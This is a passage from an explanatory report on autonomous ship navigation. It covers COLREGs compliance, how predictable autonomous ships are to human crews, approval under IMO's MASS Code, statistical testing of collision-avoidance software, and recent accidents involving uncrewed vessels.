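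The main reply is that a shared error is found sooner and one correction removes it. If 100 ships each have 20 encounters a day and share an error that causes an incident once in 10,000 encounters, the first incident comes after about five days on average. If the fleet instead runs ten versions, each on ten ships and with its own error of the same frequency, an error takes about 50 days to appear. If one incident is enough to find and correct an error, the uniform fleet has one incident and the mixed fleet has ten. This assumes that someone investigates the incident properly and that the first one is not a disaster. Uniformity also helps only with errors that appear at different times on different ships, and suspending the faulty version in a uniform fleet would stop all 100 ships instead of ten.

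Variety also has disadvantages. It adds combinations to test, and the Lighthouse runs show that different settings can create conflicts that neither program has by itself. Different suppliers' errors are not fully independent either, since the suppliers may train on the same AIS records or misread the same rule.

Ships should be uniform only where they have to predict one another, which includes classifying encounters, choosing the passing side and deciding when a stand-on vessel may act. Detection can vary. A ship could use two image recognisers from different suppliers, or a separate emergency check that shares no code with the main planner. Under the MASS Code, remote operations centres should treat abnormal situations that concern more than one autonomous ship as alarms, so two ships with the same odd behaviour should get immediate attention.

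### What the MASS Code asks after a change

IMO's MASS Code calls for an additional survey after a major modification to systems for autonomous or remote functions, such as an update that may affect the compatibility, security or stability of any software system. The same applies to a remote operations centre, which should also test that an updated control station still works with the equipment on board.

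The company should re-evaluate the ship's concept of operations, the document that describes how the ship works, after any change to hardware, software, operations or management. If the concept changes, the company should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment, and the flag State may decide how much work that requires. Testing and assurance should continue throughout the software's life, and the software should be traceable to the organisations responsible for it.

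These provisions cover a retrained policy reasonably well, although a supplier could argue that new numerical values in the same network are not a "major" modification. They are less clear about changes to settings. A company could enlarge a safety domain from 0.37 to 1 nautical mile without installing any software, but such changes altered the ships' behaviour considerably in the Lighthouse runs. A careful flag State would treat this as an operational change and ask for the fixed encounters to be repeated.

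The code does not require different makers' systems to agree. Its one-sentence section on interoperability covers compatibility with "systems, devices, applications, and technologies" and does not mention the decisions of other ships. One of the code's objectives is that all ships should coexist safely, and an avoiding manoeuvre should not create an intolerable risk to other ships. But the approval process examines each ship separately and does not require a test against another supplier's software. The COLREGs remain the only common standard of conduct.

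Weber and colleagues want universally accepted standards that would give all autonomous ships a common set of rules and algorithms, modelled on how professional mariners handle traffic. A common algorithm would spread any error to every autonomous ship. A standard that set common limits and let each maker meet them in its own way would carry less of that risk. It could specify which measurements of heading and speed to use, the smallest course change that counts as visible, and the earliest time a stand-on vessel may act.

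A standard could also make testing manageable. If 30 versions from all makers were in service, testing every pair, including each version with itself, would mean 465 combinations, and suppliers would have to give competitors access to their software. IMO or the classification societies could instead publish a few simulated reference ships, such as one that gives way early, one that gives way late and one that never gives way. With five of these, 30 versions would need 150 combinations, and each new version would add only five. The tests would expose a ship that can cope only with its own copies, though passing them would not guarantee that any two products were compatible.

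## Behaving as the crews of manned ships expect

An autonomous ship can obey the COLREGs and still alarm the officer on another ship. In the first crossing described earlier, ship A must give way to ship B, and B's officer will probably expect A to turn to starboard. A's software could instead slow the ship from 15 knots to 8, which the COLREGs also allow. If A slows down 23 minutes before the original CPA, B passes ahead at 2.1 nautical miles, slightly more than a 30-degree turn would have given.

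However, B's officer may not notice that A is slowing. A turn soon changes the angle of A's hull and, at night, the arrangement of its lights, but a loaded ship loses speed slowly and looks much the same throughout. Even if A lost all 7 knots at once, its compass bearing from B would shift by less than 2 degrees in three minutes. If, five minutes after A slows, B's officer decides that A is not going to act and slows to 8 knots as well, the ships pass about 240 metres apart. Under Rule 8, a change of course alone may be the most effective action if there is enough room.

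Officers on different ships cannot see one another's plans, so they rely on large early turns, local custom, occasional radio calls and guesses about where the other ship is going. Software that ignores these habits can surprise a crew even when it follows the rules.

### When crews act and how close they pass

*Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis by Vestre and colleagues of 13 days of AIS transmissions from Norway's exclusive economic zone. On average, ships took avoiding action about 18 to 20 minutes before their predicted closest approach, whether they were meeting head-on, crossing or overtaking. They passed each other an average of about 0.6 nautical miles apart.

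The seven-minute limit in the temporal-logic rules described earlier would let a ship start to respond long after these crews, on average, had turned. But the crews also passed much closer to other ships than the one to two miles the handbook recommends, so an autonomous ship set to the handbook distance would manoeuvre in encounters where the other ship's officers saw no need to.

Both timing and distance varied widely around the averages. If half the crews acted at 30 minutes and half at 8, the average would be 19 minutes, even though no crew acted then. A ship that always turned at 19 minutes would worry officers used to early turns and puzzle those used to late ones.

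Part of the variation depends on location. Weber and colleagues also cite Hörteborn and colleagues, who used 600,000 encounters in 36 places to estimate how much space crews keep around their ships. In the open water off Anholt, between Denmark and Sweden, the space was an oval that reached about a mile ahead and astern but only 0.4 miles to each side. In the narrow Sound between Helsingborg and Helsingør, it was closer to a circle with a radius of 0.3 miles. A ship set to keep the Anholt distances in the Sound would turn away from traffic that local crews pass every day.

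### How well officers predict one another

Weber and colleagues tested officers' guesses about other ships in a bridge simulator at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. They used the three-ship encounters at Anholt, Fehmarn and Halland that the 2023 Lighthouse study later reran with software in control. The participants were 19 Swedish navigators, including seven fourth-year students, four instructors and two pilots.

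Before each run, the navigators had ten minutes to study the traffic. They wrote down which ship they would act for, what they would do and what they expected the other two ships to do. Each then steered one of the three ships for about 25 minutes in calm, clear weather. In 11 of the 21 runs they could see suggestions from Wärtsilä's AIM program, which the researchers set to a CPA of 0.5 miles and a TCPA of 24 minutes. The researchers compared the written answers with AIM's first suggestions and with the ships' tracks.

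| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Ship the navigator would act for, and ship AIM would act for | 79% |
| Navigator's own plan, and AIM's suggestion for the same ship | 73% |
| Navigator's prediction for another ship, and AIM's suggestion for that ship | 51% |
| Navigator's prediction for another ship, and what its navigator did | 44% fully, 17% partly |

AIM's first suggestion is the manoeuvre the program would carry out if it steered the ship alone. The navigators therefore predicted an autonomous ship correctly about half the time, but they were not much better at predicting one another. The last two rows are only roughly comparable, because a prediction counted as matching AIM if it named the right type of manoeuvre, whatever its size.

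Some predictions failed because the COLREGs let a give-way vessel either turn or slow down. At Anholt, navigators disagreed about whether one ship was crossing or overtaking another. Many also considered how each of the other two ships would affect their own, but not how those two would affect each other.

Some officers expected the stand-on vessel at Fehmarn to turn early to help the others, but AIM never suggested this. A ship that strictly holds its course, as Rule 17 requires, can surprise officers who are used to more accommodating colleagues.

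At Halland, AIM suggested that a ship 12 miles from an oncoming one turn to port to keep clear of the land and a slower ship, a manoeuvre only one navigator had considered. The program suggested that the oncoming ship turn to starboard, so if both ships had followed its advice, they might have turned a head-on meeting into a crossing.

None of the wrong predictions led to a dangerous situation, because the navigators adjusted their plans as the traffic developed. This suggests that an autonomous ship doesn't have to be perfectly predictable, as long as it acts early enough for others to adapt and then keeps to its manoeuvre. The evidence is limited because the group was small, the three encounters were fairly simple and people steered every ship. A crew might adapt less easily to software that keeps replanning, as AIM did in the 2023 runs.

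### How officers used the software's advice

The researchers also judged that AIM had probably changed what the navigator did in 11 of 29 cases and had no apparent effect in 16. The other two were unclear. In interviews, some navigators compared it to a co-pilot. They particularly liked a function that played a manoeuvre forward to show where the ships would end up, although it assumed that the other ships would keep their course and speed. They tended to dismiss AIM if its first suggestions contradicted their own plans.

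Navigators whose ships only had to stand on were sometimes confused because AIM still displayed an avoiding manoeuvre. The manoeuvre was a last resort in case the other ships failed to give way, but the screen did not make that clear. The navigators all agreed that AIM lacked seamanship, which they took to include judging how a manoeuvre would affect nearby ships.

Advice of this kind could make mixed traffic more predictable, because officers who see a program's suggestions every day will learn how it behaves. But they will learn only how their own ship's program behaves, and the autonomous ship they meet may run a different one.

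### What makes an autonomous ship look trustworthy

Song's doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Human-MASS Interaction in Decision-Making for Safety and Efficiency* (2025), combines a rule-following route planner, a method for imitating human tracks and an experiment on trust. *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment in detail.

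The 26 participants were captains, officers and pilots. They watched a 225-metre bulk carrier meet a container ship crossing from its starboard side. They had been told that the bulk carrier was autonomous, but an experienced operator steered it according to a script. It always avoided a collision, turning to port or starboard at the usual time, or to starboard either unusually early or at the last feasible moment.

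After each run, the participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale for each of five stages of the encounter. Trust fell when the ship chose and carried out its manoeuvre, then partly recovered. The changes were small, with all five average ratings between 3.62 and 3.94.

Officers trusted the turn to port, which went against the COLREGs, less than the turn to starboard at the same time (p < 0.001). Song and colleagues conclude that acting too early or too late also reduces trust. The averages are consistent with this, but the paper reports no significance test for timing alone. The experiment is therefore good evidence that officers care which way a ship turns, but much weaker evidence about when it should turn.

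A very early turn could still confuse another crew. An officer who sees a ship turn 40 minutes before the closest point of approach may think it is a planned change of route and expect the ship to turn back.

The participants watched from the autonomous ship's side, as its supervisors would. Officers on the container ship would have had less information and more reason to worry. They might have trusted a late turn much less, because they could not have known it was coming.

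### Imitating crews or following the rules strictly

One way to avoid surprising other crews is to make the software steer like a typical crew. Song did this with AIS records. A neural network sorted past encounters by how the ships had manoeuvred, and a second network used those patterns to predict the tracks of the autonomous ship and its neighbours. The autonomous ship followed the human-like track until the risk became high, and then a rule-following planner took over.

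Song concludes that imitation makes encounters safer and more efficient, but the surrounding ships followed recorded tracks and could not react. The method can therefore show that a ship fits in with what crews did in the past, but not that a crew meeting it would understand its actions.

The case for imitation is strongest where custom is consistent and harmless. If every ship bound for a port slows down at the same buoy, software that does the same will fit in. Software that imitates crews also learns to keep distances that suit the Sound or the open sea, without a programmer having to define the boundary between them.

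However, software that imitates crews should copy one recognisable manoeuvre rather than average several. Suppose that half the crews at a crossing turn 40 degrees and keep their speed, while the other half keep their course and slow by 8 knots. The average is a 20-degree turn and a loss of 4 knots, which no crew chose and which is harder to recognise than either manoeuvre.

An autonomous ship that imitates human navigators also copies their breaches of the rules. For example, the navigators at Halland mentioned earlier appeared to rely on the oncoming ship. Weber and colleagues think this might count as a violation and question whether anyone should program a ship to do it.

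The more strictly an autonomous ship follows the COLREGs, the more other crews can rely on those published rules to predict what it will do. In Song's simulations, the rule-following planner kept farther from other ships than a basic planner did, but took longer and strayed farther from the route. In an encounter with several ships, raising the weight on the COLREGs from 0.6 to 1.0 changed almost nothing, so extra strictness may bring no benefit beyond some point.

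The rules should determine which ship gives way and on which side to pass, while local practice should determine the timing of the manoeuvre and the passing distance, within fixed limits like those suggested earlier for learned policies. Where local crews habitually break a rule, the software should predict the breach and leave room for it without copying it.

### Marking the ship as autonomous

*Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations* (Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel, 2022) reports a survey of licensed deck officers on how the COLREGs should change for crewless ships, whether remotely controlled or fully autonomous. The officers compared the existing wording with possible amendments and judged which would better preserve safety. They favoured minor changes to some terms and definitions, and wanted to be able to tell autonomous ships from others. They did not want the COLREGs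 to put numbers on phrases such as "ample time". Officers with more experience were slightly more open to change.

Autonomous ships can be programmed despite the wish to avoid numbers, because the figures a program needs can be settings that change with the waters the ship is in, as in MAXCMAS.

Crews who saw a special light on an autonomous ship would know that it may not answer the radio as a bridge officer would, and that nobody on board can launch a boat to help them. They would also understand why the ship was behaving unusually. Crews of yachts and fishing boats without an AIS receiver could see the light, but not an electronic label.

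There are also good reasons to leave the ship unmarked. Weber and colleagues point out that if an autonomous ship behaves as officers expect, they will not know whether it is manned. A label could make them treat it differently when the rules require the same conduct. Weber and colleagues cite a Nautilus Federation survey of almost 1,000 maritime professionals, 85 per cent of whom considered unmanned, remotely controlled ships a threat to safety at sea. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here’s why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) reports that captains and mates on Norwegian ships do not object to the technology itself but still worry about technical safety. A nervous officer on a stand-on vessel might turn away too soon and create the conflict that Rule 17 is meant to prevent.

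The trust experiment cannot settle the question because every participant knew the ship was autonomous. A fair test would show officers the same manoeuvre with and without a label identifying the ship as autonomous.

A light marking a ship as autonomous could also conflict with Rule 20, which prohibits extra lights that other crews could mistake for the prescribed ones or that make those harder to see. Crews would learn little from such a light, since the same ship may steer itself at sea and hand over to a remote operator near port. An electronic label could show whether anyone is on board and how to reach the person in charge. For now, the label is the better choice for ships that sail among vessels with AIS. A light would be worth testing where many small boats have no AIS receiver.

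No label should change which ship gives way, because section 8.1.1 of IMO's MASS Code gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones.

### Broadcasting the intended route

The navigators in the Lighthouse study wanted ships to "talk to each other" by sharing their routes. A shared route fills one of the largest gaps in what an officer knows. Suppose that, in the opening example, B's route turns north ten minutes after the ships detect each other. If A held its course and speed, the two would then sail in parallel, 4.7 miles apart. Without that route, a calculation from B's present course would predict a near miss, and A would turn unnecessarily.

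The danger is that A comes to rely on B's plan. If B delays its turn to avoid a fishing boat, A's software may detect this only when 12 minutes remain. A 30-degree turn then creates less than half as much room as it would have at the start.

An earlier simulator trial of route exchange at Chalmers found a similar problem. Participants generally trusted the shared information and most used it in their decisions, but they breached the COLREGs more often when they had it. Some may have treated the displayed plans as agreements, though the breaches alone do not prove it.

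A broadcast also has to distinguish the manoeuvres a ship plans to make from those it would make only if needed. AIM's last-resort manoeuvre confused navigators who saw it on their own bridge. Showing it on another ship's screen would be more dangerous, because that ship's officer might make room for a turn that never happens.

Autonomous ships should broadcast their routes, since their software already has them in digital form and can update them immediately. The message should include the next leg, any avoiding manoeuvre in progress and the time of the last update, but leave out contingency plans. Software that receives a route should treat it as a warning that the other ship may turn. If its own ship has to give way, it should still do so on time while there is a risk of collision, even if the other ship's broadcast route would soon remove that risk.

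### Answering the radio

Officers can also call each other on VHF, the short-range marine radio, but they almost never did in the Lighthouse runs. Weber and colleagues note that this follows official guidance, which warns against using the radio to avoid a collision, but may not reflect normal practice. Investigators still find many collisions in which one or both ships were using the radio beforehand.

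An officer who calls another ship may reach the wrong one, misunderstand an accent or keep talking when it would be better to turn. Two ships that meet head-on at 15 knots each close by half a mile a minute, so a two-minute conversation brings them a mile closer.

These are reasons for an autonomous ship not to start negotiations, but they do not justify ignoring a call. An officer who gets no reply may conclude that nobody is in control. The call may also contain information that no sensor can supply, for example that the other ship has lost its steering or is towing something below the surface.

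A remote operator can use judgement in answering another ship's call, but may be supervising other ships and need time to understand the situation. A speech system could answer at once and state the ship's name, position and present manoeuvre. Letting it agree to an unusual passing is more dangerous, because if it misheard "port to port" as "starboard to starboard", it could accept a manoeuvre that sends both ships to the same side.

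The speech system should therefore only identify the ship, state what it is doing and pass the call to the operator. It should not agree to depart from the COLREGs. If the operator agrees to an unusual manoeuvre, the navigation software must also receive the agreement, or it may turn the ship back towards the side the operator promised to leave clear.

### Would crews exploit a ship that always gives way?

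Crews who knew that an autonomous ship would always give way might be tempted not to do so themselves. Song's review includes research warning that autonomous ships may change how crews of manned ships behave, but the review does not measure the effect. A simple calculation shows when the temptation would arise.

Suppose the crew of a give-way vessel would lose four minutes by turning. If they hold their course and the other ship acts to avoid them, they lose nothing. If neither ship acts, they collide and lose the equivalent of 400,000 minutes, or about nine months of the ship's time. Holding course is then better only if the chance that the other ship fails to act is below 4 in 400,000, or 1 in 100,000.

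Officers might trust a machine with a perfect record that much, though few would trust a stranger on another bridge, who might be tired or looking the wrong way. Greater reliability could therefore increase the temptation, and crews could use a light or label to identify which ships to try it on.

Several things reduce the incentive to leave the turn to the autonomous ship. Saving four minutes matters little on most voyages, and an officer who causes a near miss may lose their job. The autonomous ship also records the encounter, so its owner can show who failed to turn. Since the MASS Code leaves the ordinary duties in place, the other crew would have no legal excuse. The temptation is probably greatest for crews of ferries and fishing boats that meet the same autonomous ship every day, because they save the time repeatedly and can learn exactly when it acts.

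Designing an autonomous ship to be too cautious can make it easier for other crews to exploit. If it turns away whenever another ship approaches, even when it is the stand-on vessel, it breaches Rule 17, and local crews learn that they need not give way. If developers later retrain its policy on those encounters, the policy may learn that other ships rarely turn, and so move aside even earlier. Each round of training would then reward crews for not giving way.

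But the ship cannot hold its course indefinitely either, because Rule 17 eventually obliges it to act. A crew who know this can always force it to manoeuvre late. The ship should therefore hold its course while the rule requires it, sound the five short blasts that signal doubt about another ship's intentions, and then act in time. Its owner can report crews who repeatedly fail to give way.

One aim in section 1.3 of the MASS Code is for autonomous and conventional ships to coexist safely, which would be difficult if one group learned to force the other out of its way. An owner could check for this by running a ship on the same route with the electronic label marking it as autonomous switched on some weeks and off in others, and comparing how late the give-way vessels turn.

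## Testing the system and judging whether it is good enough

Before an autonomous ship enters service, the flag State or an organisation it recognises, usually a classification society, must issue its safety certificate under IMO's MASS Code. The applicant submits simulations, trial reports and an argument that the ship is safe. The certifier has to judge how much this evidence proves, and can limit where and how the ship operates.

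### The approval steps

The code divides approval into five steps, which may overlap.

1. For the preliminary design, the applicant submits the concept of operations, early design documents and a high-level risk assessment that identifies the functions most critical to safety.
2. For preliminary approval, the applicant adds a full risk assessment, the task allocation summary, a list of departures from existing rules, and a verification and validation plan. Verification checks that the ship meets its technical requirements at a given stage of development. Validation checks that it is safe and dependable in real operations.
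3. During testing and simulation, the applicant carries out the plan. The flag State receives each test procedure beforehand and a report afterwards that links the results to the design documents.
4. For final approval, the applicant explains why the ship is equivalent to one that follows the ordinary rules, and proposes future surveys.
5. During operation, the ship has to keep to any conditions set at approval. Annual and intermediate surveys should include its operating records where appropriate.

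The plan in step 2 can fix the pass marks before anyone sees the results. For example, it might require the ship to pass at least 1 nautical mile from other ships in 99 per cent of open-water crossings. But the code allows changes to the plan after testing. An applicant whose ship keeps only 0.8 miles could propose that as the new standard. There may be a good reason, but the flag State should keep the original figure on file and ask for the reason in writing.

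The code recommends simulations or model tests before full-scale tests, but simulation should not replace full-scale tests. Remote operators should also take part in validation in realistic situations before the ship gets its certificate.

A ship may start operating during step 3 under a provisional certificate, which limits the period and area of testing. The flag State can issue this certificate before the full-scale test if the individual systems have passed their tests and the flag State has accepted any simulation results. During this period, the ship should have extra protection, such as a different mode of operation from the final design. For example, a ship designed to sail without a crew could carry one.

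Under the adopted code, the flag State issues provisional certificates, although IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records uncertainty before adoption about whether the flag State or the coastal State should do so. The resolution adopting the code also recognises that governments may need additional safety measures within their own jurisdictions, so an applicant planning trials off another country's coast should contact that country as well.

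### Comparing the ship with a conventional one

The basic test for approval is whether the ship meets the level of safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship". The code does not quantify this level. Matching a well-run ship is a stricter test than matching the average, because the average includes ships with tired officers and neglected equipment. Measuring collisions per encounter rather than per mile avoids making a ship look safer just because it crosses empty ocean.

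It is reasonable to compare an autonomous ship with a competently crewed ship of the same type on the same route, counting collisions per encounter and groundings and fires per voyage. But serious accidents are too rare to compare their rates directly. If crewed ships like these had one serious collision every 500 ship-years (an invented figure), autonomous ships would need about 1,500 ship-years without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that they were no worse, which would take a fleet of 20 about 75 years.

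The applicant therefore has to compare events that happen more often, such as passing too close or turning too late. It could give crews and software the same encounters in a bridge simulator. If crews came too close in 40 of 1,000 runs and the software in 25 of 1,000, the software's rate would be 1.5 percentage points lower. If the runs are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference would extend from 0.05 points worse to 3.1 points better. This would be good evidence that the software is about as good as the crews on this measure, or better.

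It would still be weak evidence about collisions. A crew that passes at 0.9 miles instead of 1 has usually chosen to, while software that does so may have failed to detect the other ship. The person signing should look at each of the 25 cases, because one unexplained failure may matter more than 24 slightly narrow passes. Recorded AIS data from the intended route offer a second comparison, because they show how far apart crews pass and when they turn.

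### A test plan in layers

Each layer of tests should add a difficulty that the previous ones left out.

| Layer | What a pass supports | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Single encounters | The software classifies ordinary encounters correctly and acts in time | Conflicting duties |
| Several ships | It can reconcile duties to different ships without constant replanning | Crews and software unlike those in the simulator |
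| Degraded sensors | It detects the chosen faults and copes with them | Faults that nobody thought to include |
| Conflicts of priority | Its choices follow the approved ranking when it knows the risks | Whether it estimates risks correctly at sea |
| Loss of connection | It can reach a fallback state without help | Long failures in bad weather or heavy traffic |
| Sea trials | The real ship handles and detects as the simulator predicted | Rare events and conditions the trial did not meet |

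For single encounters, the applicant can cover the possibilities systematically. Combining 36 bearings, five speeds, five passing distances and three levels of visibility gives 2,700 cases. If the other ship can obey the rules, act late, do nothing or turn the wrong way, the total rises to 10,800. At one second per case, a computer would finish in three hours. The applicant should add extra cases near the boundaries between head-on, crossing and overtaking, where a small measurement error can change the ship's duty.

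With several ships, there are too many combinations to cover this way. The applicant can start with difficult encounters that human navigators have already handled, such as the three-ship meetings in the Lighthouse study, and then use a search program to look for failures, as some developers do in training. At least some of the other ships should run different software or have people steering them.

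Sensor tests should include false information as well as missing information. Under the code, the plan should consider "incorrect and unexpected inputs", including their order and timing. A blank radar is fairly easy to detect, but one that freezes for 20 seconds still displays a plausible picture while a ship at 15 knots travels about 150 metres. The risk assessment should also cover events that affect several systems at once, such as heavy rain, which could degrade the radar, the cameras and the satellite link together. Faults therefore need testing in combination. Eight possible faults make 28 pairs and 56 groups of three.

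A tester can use conflict tests to find priorities that a supplier has not disclosed, even without access to the code. In the earlier example of a damaged ship near a reef, the tester could raise the chance of hitting the small boat in steps from zero to 2 per cent and record when the software stops choosing the channel and risks grounding instead. If the approved limit is 0.1 per cent and the choice changes at 0.8 per cent, the software is not applying the approved ranking.

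Testers should interrupt the ship's connection at awkward moments, such as halfway through a turn or while one operator is handing over to another. Under the code, two locations should never control the ship at the same time, so testers should also restore the connection and check which location has control. They should test delays as well as complete failures, because with a five-second delay at 15 knots, an operator sees the ship about 39 metres behind its true position. They should also simulate an intruder in the operations centre. The ship should then enter a fallback state until it has a secure connection or somebody can take control from another safe location.

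A good sea trial uses both simulated and real ships as targets. A simulated ship added to the navigation system can come dangerously close without risking anyone, and tests how the real hull responds. It does not test whether the cameras and radar would have detected that ship. A real ship tests detection, but has to keep a safe distance.

If people on board intervene, the team should replay the recording in a simulator to estimate what the software would have done. An intervention counts as a failure if the ship would have broken a limit without it. Leaving all interventions out of the results would reward the applicant for having an alert crew.

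### What 3,000 clean encounters prove

If software fails in a proportion *p* of encounters, and the encounters are independent, its chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. With 3,000 encounters and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is just under 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, but the test alone cannot show that. A few failures raise the number of encounters needed for the same bound.

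| Failures seen | Approximate 95% upper bound | Encounters needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |
| 6 | 11.8/*n* | 11,850 |

Whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on what counts as a failure. A ship with 20 encounters a day has 7,300 a year, so it would fail about seven times a year. That may be tolerable if a failure means passing slightly too close, but not if it means a collision. To support a claim of less than one collision per 10 million encounters, the applicant would need 30 million encounters without a collision, which would take a fleet of 20 such ships about 205 years.

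Simulation can produce 30 million encounters, but they are not independent. If 3,000 runs consist of 100 small variations on each of 30 basic situations, software that handles one variation will probably handle most of the others. A common approximation for the effective number of independent tests is

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of variations on each situation and ρ is the correlation between their results. With *m* = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 runs are worth about 275, and the bound rises to 1.1 per cent. If all the variations of a situation always give the same result, the runs are worth only 30 and the bound is about 10 per cent.

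Simulated encounters are not fully representative either. The simulator may leave out unlit boats, strange radar echoes and officers who misunderstand a radio call. If such things occur in 5 per cent of real encounters and the software fails in 2 per cent of those, its overall failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000, even if it never fails in the simulator. Running more simulations would not reveal this. The simulator may also contain too many difficult cases, which makes the software look worse than it is. The applicant can correct for that by weighting each type of encounter by its share of real traffic, if somebody has measured those shares.

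A software change weakens the evidence further, because the encounters without failures were run on the old version. If a team finds six failures in 3,000 encounters, corrects the software and reruns the same 3,000 without a failure, it cannot claim an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, because it changed the software to pass those encounters. The original test supports an upper bound of about 4 in 1,000 for the old version, and the new version needs to be tested on a fresh set of encounters.

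Some evidence from testing the old version may still apply to the new one. If both versions choose the same manoeuvre in 2,850 of 3,000 recorded encounters, the team can concentrate on the other 150. But the team also has to explain why the change would not affect encounters that were not recorded. This is easier after correcting one written rule than after retraining a neural network.

The person signing will therefore have to approve the ship before statistics alone can justify it. A sensible approval widens the operational envelope in stages. The ship might first run with a full crew watching until it has had 3,000 real encounters, then with a small crew and a remote operator, and then with nobody on board, at first only in daylight and light traffic. The approval should state in advance how many failures would stop the ship from moving to the next stage, because otherwise people may explain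 away each failure.

### Trials and accidents at sea

Public information about cargo-ship trials is still too limited for these calculations. Japan told IMO's Maritime Safety Committee about the second stage of its MEGURI 2040 project, which uses four vessels and two remote operations centres, but the committee's summary doesn't give distances or the numbers of encounters and interventions. A single good voyage would also be weak evidence, because even if a ship had 60 encounters and no interventions, the upper bound on its intervention rate would be about 5 per cent per encounter.

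The accidents with the clearest public accounts involve much smaller vessels. On 19 September 2025, the 22.4-metre crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend and the 4.58-metre uncrewed survey vessel X18 collided in a wind farm off the east coast of England. *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026), from the British government's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), gives the known facts. X18 was doing an underwater survey and sank. Iceni Legend had six people on board and took in water, but nobody was hurt and it returned to port unaided. The sky was clear and the sun was low.

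The investigators have finished their work but have not yet published the causes. CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* contains an anonymous report, probably about the same accident, which says the crewed vessel was heading into the sun's reflection and its crew did not see the low uncrewed vessel.

An earlier collision has produced more detailed findings. On 10 August 2024, a recreational boat travelling at about 20 knots on Lake Erie hit a US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) research vessel less than 5 metres long. The boat's operator had a minor injury and the research vessel was a total loss. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*, only about a foot of the research vessel showed above the water, in three-foot waves. Its remote pilot was working from home,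 with the vessel's navigation cameras switched off. The recreational boat's AIS receiver and radar were also off, which the rules allowed for a boat of that size.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the boat's operator could not easily have seen the vessel and that the vessel had no proper lookout. According to Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026), the vessel was in a mode that returned it to its position if it drifted more than 150 feet away, while the pilot monitored it passively. The NTSB considered this too little supervision for an area with regular boat traffic. It recommended that NOAA match its monitoring to each vessel's actual autonomy, operating area and mode.

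That recommendation applies equally to a cargo ship. A ship holding its position in a fallback state may look safe on an operator's screen while another vessel is heading straight for it. The sea trials should therefore include a boat that approaches a stationary ship at a safe offset and does not give way.

The NTSB also wants NOAA to test whether people on other vessels in the area can detect each of its uncrewed vessels. A boat travelling at 20 knots covers 200 metres in about 19 seconds, so its crew would have little time to react if they noticed an uncrewed vessel only at that distance. A container ship is much easier to see, but the same test would be useful for its lights, sound signals and any label marking it as autonomous.

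Military tests have failed in different ways. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, which carries a Reuters investigation, describes a test off California in which one autonomous boat stalled and another hit it and vaulted over its deck. In a separate test, an autonomous boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier. Testing each system by itself could miss a communication fault like this, which is a good reason to test the whole ship.

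CHIRP's *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number* describes an uncrewed vessel and its support vessel leaving a fuelling jetty as a crowd of yachts was entering the harbour. The yachts surrounded both vessels, which could no longer manoeuvre safely. Any traffic limit in an operational envelope therefore needs to count vessels about to arrive as well as those already nearby.

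We cannot calculate a collision rate from these cases, because the accounts do not include the number of encounters the vessels completed safely. The cases also provide little evidence of how well a large ship's software avoids collisions, because the vessel on Lake Erie was only holding its position and the causes of the X18 collision are still unpublished.

### National and class rules

IMO's MASS Code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, though the resolution adopting it invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable. National authorities therefore deal with most of the uncrewed vessels now at sea. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* (2026), an instruction dated 1 June, gives local officials non-binding guidance on assessing these vessels. It does not implement the MASS Code.

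For vessels that don't need Coast Guard inspection, the instruction encourages owners to give notice and have a concept of operations ready. The concept of operations should cover the sensors, control modes, emergency procedures, cyber security and operator training, and explain how the vessel and its operator will comply with the COLREGs, especially on lookout, manoeuvring, navigation and lights. Local officials can restrict operations until they have assessed the risks.

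A month later, the Coast Guard reminded operators to give notice. It had found several uncrewed operations in and near major West Coast port approaches that nobody had coordinated with local officials (Marine Technology News, *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels*, 2026).

Inspected vessels face stricter limits. Local officials must send each proposal to headquarters for a recommendation and cannot set a crew below the legal minimum. The Coast Guard may allow trials under human supervision, and it encourages owners to record hours of use, alarms, maintenance and efficiency gains. Owners should also record the number of encounters and interventions, which are needed to calculate a failure rate.

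The instruction does not apply to small NOAA research vessels, because of a separate law, although the Coast Guard can still act on an immediate safety concern. The vessel in the Lake Erie collision appears to fall under this exemption. The NTSB has recommended that the Coast Guard develop national standards for visibility, collision avoidance and navigational safety, and put them into regulations.

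The MASS Code refers to IACS unified requirements for software. UR E22 covers computer-based systems, and UR E26 and UR E27 cover the cyber resilience of ships and their equipment. The code also lists general standards for functional safety and software quality. None of the listed titles is specifically about machine learning. Individual classification societies publish their own guidance on autonomous ships and AI, so the person signing should ask which documents the society used and which parts of the learned policy it examined.

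The code's software principles support some more specific requests. Their call for auditable data sources is a good basis for asking where the training data came from. Their one-sentence provision against unintended bias could justify asking for a separate failure rate for each type of vessel, since a system trained mostly on large ships may do worse with wooden fishing boats.

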